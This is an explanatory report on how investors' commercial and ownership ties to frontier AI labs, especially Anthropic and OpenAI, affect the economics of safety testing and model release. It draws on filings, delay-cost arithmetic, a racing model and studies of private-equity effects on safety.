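# How investors' commercial ties to frontier AI labs affect safety and release decisions

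## Who finances the frontier labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. The main American ones are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and his rocket company, SpaceX, now owns. The computing capacity for these models is expensive. Google and Meta can pay for it with their advertising profits, while Anthropic and OpenAI have raised enormous sums from cloud companies, chip makers, investment funds, banks and, in Anthropic's case since November 2026, the general public.

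A release decision is a lab's choice to publish a finished model, delay it, limit who may use it, or withhold it. The people who make that choice, and the investors behind them, may have a conflict of interest, meaning that their duty differs from what would profit them. For example, a director has a clear conflict of interest if they must judge whether a model is safe and own shares that will rise if it ships this month.

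Conflicts are harder to trace with a strategic investor, a shareholder that also sells to, buys from or competes with the lab. In its prospectus for share buyers, Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" and called the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). An investor with a reason to want an early release may have no legal power to demand one, or may have that power and never use it.

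### Shares, loans and votes

Equity investors buy shares, which give them a claim on profits and rise or fall in value with the company. Debt is a loan that the company must repay with interest, however it performs. A convertible note begins as debt and can turn into shares on agreed terms. Amazon financed Anthropic partly with convertible notes, some of which became shares when Anthropic went public. The rest can convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12%, a cap that Amazon chose not to waive for the offering. Full conversion would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%, according to Lichtenberg.

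When a company issues new shares, existing holders own a smaller percentage of it. Investors call this dilution, and it is why ownership figures for AI labs go out of date within months.

Most shares carry a vote in the election of directors, who oversee management, but Anthropic has also issued non-voting shares on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that opened its public offering, each Class A share, the kind that the public buys, carries one vote. Class N shares carry the same claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. Their holders are mainly "strategic business partners". When such a partner sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally turn into Class A, so whether a share carries a vote depends mainly on who holds it.

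Anthropic and the commercial company of OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors of both companies have wide discretion in this balancing, so they may delay a model at the shareholders' expense or decide that a delay would cost too much.

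### Who owns what

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI group and xAI each belong to a larger listed company, so outsiders can invest in the lab only by buying shares in its parent company. SpaceX, which owns xAI according to CBS News's *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026), went public in June 2026. It sold $75 billion of shares, not counting any extra shares sold to its banks, at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

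Anthropic and OpenAI are independent companies, and their shareholders change with each funding round. Anthropic's prospectus gives recent figures for its two big strategic investors. The information on OpenAI is less complete. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) lists stakes for the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft, but these date from a reorganization in October 2025, before the company's largest sale of shares.

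| Lab | Main owners | Date of figures | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, both without votes; founders, staff, funds, other suppliers and the public hold the rest | November 2026 | A trust elects the majority; the founders' special share outvotes all others for the remaining seats |
| OpenAI | Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation about 26%; SoftBank about 13% | October 2025 for the first two; October 2026 for SoftBank | The OpenAI Foundation |
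| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Current | Alphabet's management runs the lab; Alphabet's founders hold shares with ten votes each |
| Meta | Public shareholders and Mark Zuckerberg | Current | Zuckerberg, whose ten-vote shares carry a majority |
| xAI | SpaceX | June 2026 | SpaceX's management, under Musk, runs the lab |

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and the offering closed the next day. Anthropic (2026) reported the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion before fees. The total includes 147 million extra shares that the underwriters, the banks that prepare and sell an offering for a fee, had an option to buy and bought in full. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion, and the remaining $2 billion or so went to existing shareholders who sold part of their holdings.

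Alongside the public offering, Anthropic privately sold 313 million Class N shares at the same price to seven companies that make chips or rent out computing capacity: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. The sale raised another $26 billion. Google paid about $10 billion of this, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Google's and AMD's purchases counted toward financing they had already conditionally promised, so nearly half of the $26 billion was previously promised money that arrived sooner.

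Amazon bought no shares in the private sale but remains the larger of Anthropic's two big cloud shareholders, with 14.6% to Google's 13.4%. These figures exclude the underwriters' extra shares, which Zinner notes dilute both stakes slightly. By Lichtenberg's count, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offering price, against roughly $51 billion that the companies had invested. The companies have already recorded some of the gain. Amazon reported $62.9 billion in gains on its privately held investments between January and September 2026, mostly from Anthropic shares, so its reported profits move with Anthropic's valuation.

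Lichtenberg gives Anthropic's valuation as $1.5 trillion. But if Amazon's 1.94 billion shares make up 14.6% of the company, about 13.3 billion shares are outstanding, worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 each. The higher figure presumably also counts shares that Anthropic has yet to issue, such as those for staff options and unconverted notes.

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for its own public offering but had not chosen a date. Its largest private round closed on March 31, 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported $122 billion in committed capital and a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Three companies committed nine-tenths of the capital. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Of Amazon's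 money, $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. At the round's valuation, Amazon's unconditional $15 billion buys a little under 2% of OpenAI, and the full $50 billion would buy about 6%.

SoftBank paid its share in three parts, the last on October 1, 2026. It has now put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for about 13% of the company, according to the Chinese business site 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). It raised the final $10 billion by selling bonds, which it must repay whatever happens to OpenAI's value.

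SoftBank's figures also help update the older figures for the Foundation and Microsoft. SoftBank held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Its new $30 billion bought roughly 3.5% more at the $852 billion valuation, but its total stake rose only to 13% because the same round diluted its existing shares. Similar dilution would leave the Foundation with an estimated 22% or 23% and Microsoft with 23% or 24%, before counting whatever Microsoft bought in the round. The Foundation's stake could grow again, because at the end of 2025 it held rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, on top of $140.2 billion in equity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

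The size of an investor's stake in a lab is a poor guide to its control, meaning its power to choose the lab's directors. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was slightly larger than the OpenAI Foundation's after the reorganization, but the Foundation appoints and removes the directors. In its annual report, Microsoft (2026) accounts for OpenAI under the equity method, which American accounting rules reserve for holdings that bring significant influence without control. The gap between ownership and control is wider at Anthropic, where Amazon's and Google's shares carry no vote in any ordinary election of directors. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no such gap, because the parent company both funds and runs the lab.

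A minority shareholder can still matter to a lab as a supplier. Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over its financing and rent that do not depend on votes, though Zinner adds that their existence does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. OpenAI is a major customer of Microsoft, its largest shareholder. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports, from Microsoft's quarterly filing, that OpenAI generated $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue between July and September 2026, about 11% of the total. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of an earlier filing, so that one quarter's revenue equalled about three-quarters of the commitment. A slowdown at the lab could hurt such an investor's sales well before it lowered the value of the investor's stake.

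### Private equity firms, sovereign funds and banks

A private equity firm pools investors' money to buy companies or large stakes in them, which it later sells. A sovereign fund invests on behalf of a state. Both kinds of investor appear in the labs' funding announcements, usually in long lists that don't show how much each investor contributed.

OpenAI named the private equity firm TPG as a co-leader of its March 2026 funding round, together with SoftBank, the venture capital firm a16z, D. E. Shaw Ventures, MGX (an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi) and accounts advised by the fund manager T. Rowe Price. Blackstone, another private equity firm, also invested, as did Singapore's state-owned Temasek, funds affiliated with the asset manager BlackRock and more than a dozen other institutions.

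The announcement gives no individual sums, but subtraction shows the most that the smaller investors could have put in. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank account for $110 billion of the $122 billion, and individuals who bought through their banks account for more than $3 billion. That leaves less than $9 billion, or about 1% of OpenAI at the round's price, for all other investors combined, including Microsoft. Some of these firms may also hold older shares, but TPG or Blackstone can have bought only a very small stake in this round, and any larger influence would have to come from something other than the shares.

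Anthropic announced that its last private round, in May 2026, raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. GIC (2026), a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, published the same announcement on its site, with statements from the investment firms Altimeter Capital and Dragoneer. Investors in Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025 included GIC, the Qatar Investment Authority, Blackstone, TPG and funds affiliated with BlackRock.

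Banks mostly lend and advise. Eleven banks back a credit line of about $4.7 billion for OpenAI, which had borrowed nothing from it when the March round closed. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's public offering, with twenty other banks in lesser roles. Eight of OpenAI's lenders were also among Anthropic's underwriters: the two leaders, JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Wells Fargo, Mizuho, Royal Bank of Canada and UBS. OpenAI's other three lenders include HSBC and Santander. An underwriter earns its fee when an offering goes ahead, so it has an interest in the timing, but the role doesn't make it a long-term owner.

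### Investors in more than one lab

Several of the largest financiers have money in rival labs. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, has promised up to $50 billion to OpenAI, and sells its own Nova models. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest shareholder at the last published count, bought Anthropic stock in the private sale of November 2026. Nvidia took part in that sale and in OpenAI's March round, and it sells the chips OpenAI uses to train its models. Google owns part of Anthropic and all of Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models compete with Claude for many business customers.

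Some financial investors also back both Anthropic and OpenAI. Altimeter and Dragoneer appear in both labs' 2026 announcements. Blackstone, TPG and BlackRock's affiliated funds bought into Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026.

The effect of these double holdings is unclear. An investor with equal stakes in two labs should mind a delay at one less than an investor in that lab alone would, because some of the lost customers would go to the other lab. The delay might barely affect a chip maker that supplies both. Google could even gain if a late Claude model led buyers to choose Gemini, though it would lose on its Anthropic shares and on the fees from reselling Claude.

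The stakes are rarely equal, however. Amazon's Anthropic shares were worth about $161 billion at the offering price, more than ten times the unconditional part of its OpenAI investment. Amazon would probably lose far more from a long delay at Anthropic than it could recover through OpenAI's gains.

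## Why delaying a model costs money, and what financial pressure does to safety elsewhere

Suppose that a lab has finished a model and its safety staff want 90 more days to test it. A lab that sought only profit would weigh two sums. Waiting costs it D, the revenue and market position that it gives up in the meantime. Releasing now exposes it to an accident or misuse that the extra testing would have prevented. If p is the probability of such an event and L is what the event would cost the lab, the lab should delay when

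p × L > D

L includes damages and fines, revenue lost when customers leave, and any drop in the price at which the lab could sell shares. It excludes H, the harm to everyone else. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients suffer, but L includes only what the lab itself pays or loses as a result. Economists call such uncompensated harm an externality.

As an invented example, let p be 1%, L $20 billion, H $500 billion and D $1 billion. The lab's expected loss from an early release is $200 million, which is less than D, so it releases. The expected loss to everyone, including the lab, is $5.2 billion, which is more than D, so someone who counted all of it would wait.

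D is also a poor measure of what the public loses by waiting. When a business buys ChatGPT instead of waiting for a new Claude, Anthropic loses the sale but the business still gets a capable model. But users often gain more from a model than they pay for it, and D leaves out that extra benefit. A profit-seeking lab could therefore be too slow to release a very useful and fairly safe model. For a model that could do enormous damage, the missing H is likely to outweigh both corrections.

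Directors of Anthropic and of OpenAI's commercial company may depart from this reasoning and give weight to H, because both companies are public benefit corporations, but shareholders' financial interests give them little reason to do so.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning to share buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a disaster would kill the shareholders too, so the harm isn't wholly external to them, but a shareholder who considers only their own life leaves out nearly all of the about eight billion lives at risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the same filing contains little about the risks to the rest of the public, and wants AI companies to produce a second kind of prospectus. The imbalance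 arises because a prospectus is meant to inform people who might buy shares, so a danger to outsiders belongs in it mainly when it could cost the buyers money.

### What widens the gap and what narrows it

Limited liability caps L. Victims can claim against a company's assets, but shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price. If one of its models caused $5 trillion of damage, other people would bear at least $3.9 trillion of it, even if victims won every lawsuit.

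The ceiling on shareholders' losses matters for catastrophes and for companies whose shares are already nearly worthless, but hardly for a lawsuit over a few billion dollars. Shareholders in a failing company have little left to lose and would keep the gains if a risky release saved it, so a rich lab has more reason to be careful than one close to failure.

Labs also have a financial reason to be careful, because an accident could damage their reputation. A lab's valuation rests mostly on profits it expects years from now, which depend on customers continuing to trust it. One serious accident could cost far more in future sales than in damages. But customers can punish a lab only for harm they can trace to it. If someone used a model to write better malware, there might be no sign of which company built the model.

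Lawsuits turn part of H into L, because a court can make the lab pay for harm to outsiders. They work best when there is an identifiable victim, a clear causal link and a defendant with money, and badly when the harm is spread thinly over millions of people or exceeds the defendant's assets.

Business customers also want dependable products. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that, in a survey of 820 organizations in the first half of 2026, 55% named reliability and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as their top difficulty in adopting generative AI, and 53% pointed to privacy and security. A lab that sells these customers an unreliable or insecure model can expect to lose contracts.

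The reliability that customers pay for overlaps only partly with safety. A bank wants correct answers and secure data. It gains nothing directly when a model refuses to help a stranger with a dangerous virus, and it loses time when the same safeguard blocks its own staff by mistake. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that safeguards on its Astra model could slow, pause or stop legitimate work. It also reports that Anthropic told customers its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. Those reductions could come from more accurate safeguards, with no loss of safety, or from looser ones. Customers would be pleased either way, which limits how far anyone can rely on them to reward caution.

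### Shareholders who own a little of everything

The inequality leaves out the other investments of a lab's shareholders. Many own shares in hundreds of other companies, usually through pension or index funds. If a model caused a wave of cyberattacks, those companies would lose money too, so a diversified shareholder would bear part of H. Madison Condon made this argument about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), which says that investors who own shares across the whole market could profit by pressing oil companies to cut emissions, even at the oil companies' expense.

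To put this in symbols, let an investor own a fraction a of the lab and a fraction b of every other listed company, and let M be the part of H that falls on those other companies. The investor gains from a delay when

p × (aL + bM) > aD

An index fund that owns the same fraction of every company has a equal to b, so the condition becomes p × (L + M) > D, and the fund counts all the harm to listed companies. A founder with most of their wealth in the lab has b close to zero, so the original inequality applies. Amazon and Google are in between, since a disaster that damaged online commerce or cloud computing would hurt their main businesses.

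There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this argument. M leaves out deaths, lost liberties and the losses of people who own no shares. Diversified investors also own companies that would use the new model and lose out when it is delayed, so diversification raises the cost of waiting as well as the cost of an accident. The investors who best fit the theory also have little say, least of all at Anthropic, where the founders and a trust choose the board.

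### How rivals make caution more expensive

Much of D depends on what other labs do in the meantime. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

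The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it values that outcome at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking a win away from an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when

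s = μ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. Safety falls with more teams and with more enmity, and it rises when capability counts for more than risk-taking.

The table applies the paper's formulas with μ set to 1. It also covers two cases in which the teams know more.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
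|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More information about capabilities raises the risk in every row of the table, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as it can without being overtaken, which is many if it has a long lead and almost none if the race is close.

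In the model, firms such as Altimeter and Dragoneer, which back both Anthropic and OpenAI, should have a lower e than someone who owns shares in only one of the labs, so they should be less eager for a race. That would lower the risk only if such investors could influence how much safety work a lab does.

Coming second hurts a lab less in the real market than in the model. Labs sell side by side and release new AI systems every few months, so a lab that comes second in one round is still in business for the next. But the model also understates the incentive to take risks, because its teams cut their precautions even though each bears the full loss from a disaster, with no limited liability and no outsiders to absorb any of it.

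### A 90-day delay at Anthropic

Anthropic's filings for its public offering allow a rough estimate of D. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's revenue between July and September 2026 at $16.956 billion, slightly above the $16.8 billion in earlier news reports. Anthropic also warned that it "may imminently" meet a threshold for AI-accelerated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for assessing a model's risks and deciding whether to develop or release it. Meeting the threshold would bring extra safety requirements but not necessarily a delay, though a safety delay at Anthropic is easy enough to imagine.

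If Anthropic held back one new model for 90 days and kept selling its existing ones, the cost would depend on the share of its revenue it lost over that period. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic brings in $16.6 billion every 90 days. The research firm Sacra estimates that sales had reached a rate of $80 billion a year by the end of October, or $19.7 billion over 90 days.

| Share of revenue lost (assumed) | Loss at the third quarter's rate | Loss at $80 billion a year |
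|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.8 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 10% | $1.7 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 25% | $4.1 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 50% | $8.3 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 100% | $16.6 billion | $19.7 billion |

To lose everything, Anthropic would have to withdraw its existing models as well.

Most companies that sell less also spend less, so they lose only part of each dollar of missed sales. Anthropic mostly can't cut its largest cost, compute and infrastructure, which came to $9.863 billion in the third quarter, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If Anthropic could stop paying for unused capacity, a lost dollar of sales would cost it 42 cents before other savings. But most of this spending falls under compute commitments, contracts that require the lab to pay for capacity in future years, so it loses nearly the whole dollar.

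Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage", according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The minimum is $110 billion for Amazon through April 2036 and at least $44.9 billion for Microsoft through May 2033. Google's minimum, which runs through July 2033, rose from about $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the November filing. Anthropic can end these contracts early only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. These terms largely protect the three companies, as suppliers, from a delay in releasing a model, which would affect them mainly through the value of their shares.

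One large arrangement is more flexible. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, under two agreements that together cost about $3.1 billion a month once all of the capacity is running. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that run to January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic could leave the first by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. A 90-day delay that began in December 2026 would therefore end before Anthropic saved any money.

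#### Could Anthropic afford it?

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of these commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic owes this amount whether or not the model ships, so it doesn't belong in D, but it does reduce the money Anthropic has to absorb a loss.

Anthropic has plenty of that money at present. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company had $131 billion on hand before the offering, and calculated that its operations had brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year. At the end of June, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held larger reserves among companies outside banking, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Anthropic expects to net about $117 billion more from the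 public offering and the accompanying private sale, according to Zinner.

Together these come to roughly $248 billion, ignoring what Anthropic spent between the end of June and the offering. That is three and a half times the year's compute and infrastructure bills. Even if every customer left for the full 90 days, Anthropic would lose $16.6 billion, less than 7% of the total. A delay of this length does not threaten Anthropic's solvency, and its board could budget for one in advance.

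Anthropic's later bills will be harder to pay. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year's $70.7 billion leaves about $381 billion for the remaining three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in only $68 billion a year. Some of the later spending may never happen, since $213.8 billion of an earlier total of $895.4 billion was either cancellable or dependent on conditions such as a supplier finding finance. Even so, Anthropic has to grow a great deal to pay for what it has ordered. Williams thinks it could struggle if demand for its products is close to saturation.

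Anthropic must order capacity years before it knows what the capacity will earn. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that the company tries to guard against this by planning around a low-growth scenario that it expects to beat about nine times in ten. A delay would use some of the margin this leaves for a disappointing year. One delay in an otherwise good year should fit within that margin, but several in a bad year might not.

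Lost revenue can also delay financing. If Anthropic misses revenue targets, Google can defer some of the $10 billion it has yet to provide, although Anthropic has exceeded the targets so far.

#### Losing ground to rivals

The table of 90-day losses leaves out revenue lost after the model ships. Suppose Anthropic's revenue would otherwise grow by 20% a quarter, and the delay stops growth for one quarter, after which it resumes at the same rate. Anthropic loses $3.4 billion in the quarter of the delay, and its revenue stays a quarter behind in every later period, so the loss over four quarters comes to $18.2 billion. The four-quarter loss would be $3.7 billion at 5% growth and $61.7 billion at 47%, the third quarter's actual rate.

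These cases are pessimistic, because a single late model would probably slow growth without stopping it. But they show that a company growing this fast could lose much more from a lasting slowdown in growth than from three months of weaker sales.

Anthropic's recent results give some hint of how much model quality matters. Its revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when several Claude models disappointed users while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. But he also mentions seasonal effects and customers' worries about data retention, and growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger, so these figures don't show what a 90-day delay would cost.

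A shortage of computing capacity would reduce the money lost by delaying a model. The analyst Nick Patience reports that in a November survey by Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. If customers already want more of the existing models than Anthropic can supply, holding back a new one may lose few sales at first. But some of those limits come from customers' price plans rather than a shortage, and frustrated customers are also the most likely to try a rival.

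Estimates of the value of speed can mislead for the same reason. According to The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, every server that Anthropic starts up sooner "could be wildly profitable". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the gain at $1.3 billion for each month that new capacity opens early. That gain comes from having more servers, and delaying a model loses little of it if older models can keep the servers busy.

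Competitive position therefore looks like the real constraint on a 90-day delay, while solvency would become a concern in later years if growth falters. The original inequality shows how much this matters. Suppose an accident would cost Anthropic $50 billion. If D is $1.7 billion, a delay is financially worthwhile when the extra testing lowers the probability of an accident by more than about 3 percentage points. If D is $18.2 billion, the reduction has to be more than 36 points. Counting another $500 billion of harm to outsiders would lower those thresholds to 0.3 points and about 3 points.

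The larger figure for D would be much smaller if the other labs also waited. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow its frontier work on its own, and that it sees value in slowing down only if the whole industry does.

### Evidence from nursing homes, hospitals and factories

The argument so far rests on theory and arithmetic. Economists and medical researchers have measured how financial pressure affects safety in older industries, where harm is common enough to count.

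The best-known work is on US nursing homes. Private equity firms owned less than 1% of skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9% by 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). Simply comparing death rates at these homes with those at other homes would be misleading, because firms choose which homes to buy and patients choose where to go.

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, accounted for firms choosing which nursing homes to buy by comparing how each purchased home changed after the sale with how other homes changed over the same years. They accounted for patients choosing their homes by using distance, since people tend to pick a home nearby, and how close they live to a private equity home should have little to do with how ill they are. The data covered more than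 12,400 homes, according to Better Care Playbook.

The published version, *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024), estimates the increase in mortality at 11%. Homes under private equity ownership took in healthier patients, which would have hidden the effect in a simpler study. They also had fewer nursing staff and met care standards less often, both of which probably explain part of the increase. The estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, so it may not hold for everyone.

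*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) used a similar before-and-after design to compare 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 comparable hospitals that they had not. The data came from Medicare records from 2009 to 2019. Hospital-acquired complications, such as falls and infections, rose by about 25% relative to the comparison group. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, possibly because the bought hospitals had begun treating younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere.

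By contrast, *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found that workplace injuries fell after private equity firms bought listed American companies. Compared with similar workplaces, injury rates at the companies' individual workplaces fell by roughly 11% to 15% of their earlier level, and stayed lower. One explanation is that a company that has left the stock market no longer has to meet shareholders' quarterly expectations, so it can pay for equipment and training that take years to recover their cost.

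*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found a matching pattern among companies that stayed listed. It combined workplace injury records from the federal safety regulator with stock analysts' profit forecasts. Injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at companies that met or just beat the forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Companies struggling to meet forecasts seem to have raised workloads and cut discretionary spending. This is a correlation, and some other difference between the companies could explain part of it.

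The results are more consistent than they first appear, because financial pressure did less damage to safety where more of the harm fell on the company, as the inequality would lead one to expect. An employer pays for many injuries itself, through insurance premiums, lost working time and staff who quit, so L is a fair part of the total harm. A nursing home bears less of the harm from poor care, because patients can't easily judge quality in advance and the government often pays the bill whatever the quality. Caskey and Ozel also found a weaker link between profit targets and injuries where a company's insurance premiums responded more strongly to its injury claims.

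Harm from an AI model mostly resembles the nursing home case, because outsiders can't inspect the safety work behind a release and many of the people at risk aren't customers. Caskey and Ozel's result applies most directly to Anthropic, which is newly listed and has analysts' forecasts of its own to meet. Disappointed shareholders can't outvote its founders and its trust, which should weaken the pressure to meet those forecasts, but its founders and staff still own shares whose price moves with each quarter's results.

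The findings on private equity apply much less easily to AI labs. In a buyout, the private equity firm usually acquires the whole company, or enough of it to appoint the directors, replace the managers and set the budget. It often pays with borrowed money that the company must repay, and it plans to sell within several years. It can decide on its own to cut the number of nurses on a ward. TPG, Blackstone and Amazon cannot make such decisions at OpenAI or Anthropic, where others choose the directors.

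Google DeepMind, Meta's AI group and xAI do have owners with that kind of control, but those owners run the labs as part of a larger business and have no planned date for selling them. A before-and-after comparison like the nursing home study also needs thousands of homes and a steady count of deaths. Nobody can run one on frontier labs, because there are only about five and none has yet caused a disaster of the kind their critics fear most.

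## What investors can require without a vote

Shareholders who cannot elect a lab's directors can still put conditions on the lab by contract. In 2025 Google had no votes at Anthropic, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings, according to court documents reported in Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*. But Google sold Anthropic computing capacity, and in 2026 it promised more money on terms that include revenue targets.

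A contractual right takes effect when a specified event happens, even if every director opposes it. How much the right affects a release decision depends on whether delaying a model could trigger that event, and on how much the resulting loss would hurt the lab.

| Source of influence | What triggers it | What refusing costs the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid in stages | The lab reaches a milestone, such as installing a set amount of computing capacity | The next instalment |
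| Conditions on funding | The lab misses a target or deadline, for example for revenue or a change of legal structure | Some of the promised money, or a wait for it |
| Exclusive supply | The lab wants to buy from, or sell through, another cloud company | A possible lawsuit, and discounts or capacity that may be hard to replace |
| Rights to consult or be informed | The lab plans an important decision | A breach of contract, though complying costs little except secrecy |
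| Rights to use the models | The lab builds something that the licence covers | A breach of contract; if it complies, it loses some control over its technology |
| Threat to withdraw | Any decision that the investor strongly dislikes | Future money, capacity or staff, if the lab can't find them elsewhere |

Delaying a model's release is most likely to matter when the lab has to meet a revenue target. A delay wouldn't breach an exclusive supply contract, and the lab could keep installing chips while its staff ran more tests. An investor could also threaten to withdraw over any release decision, but the lab may not believe the threat if the investor would lose a great deal by leaving.

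### What the FTC found in three partnerships

Most of these contracts are confidential. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law, can order companies to supply information without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is a staff study of the Microsoft-OpenAI, Amazon-Anthropic and Google-Anthropic partnerships. It uses information the five companies supplied up to September 2024, including internal documents, and public information up to January 2025. Staff grouped or anonymized many findings to protect trade secrets, so they often attribute a term to "at least one" partnership without naming it.

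At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Neither right is a veto, but an investor who hears of a planned delay early can object while the lab is still deciding, which ordinary shareholders can't do. One cloud company also saw weekly revenue trends and customer updates from its partner lab, so it could have noticed the commercial effects of a delay quickly.

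One director sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for over three years, and at least one partnership between an investor and a lab let employees of one company work inside the other.

The term that most directly affects releases is about timing. In at least one partnership, the lab effectively could not launch a new model on its own service before launching it on the investor's cloud. It also could not attract customers to its own service by offering a substantially better model there. One cloud company described simultaneous access to new models as its "core ask" in internal notes.

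A parity clause like this could hinder a gradual release, though it doesn't force a lab to release anything. Suppose a lab wanted to offer a risky model only through its own service for the first month, so that its staff could watch for misuse and cut off suspicious accounts. Under a strict clause, the lab would have to give the cloud company's customers the model at the same time, keep it from everyone, or negotiate an exception.

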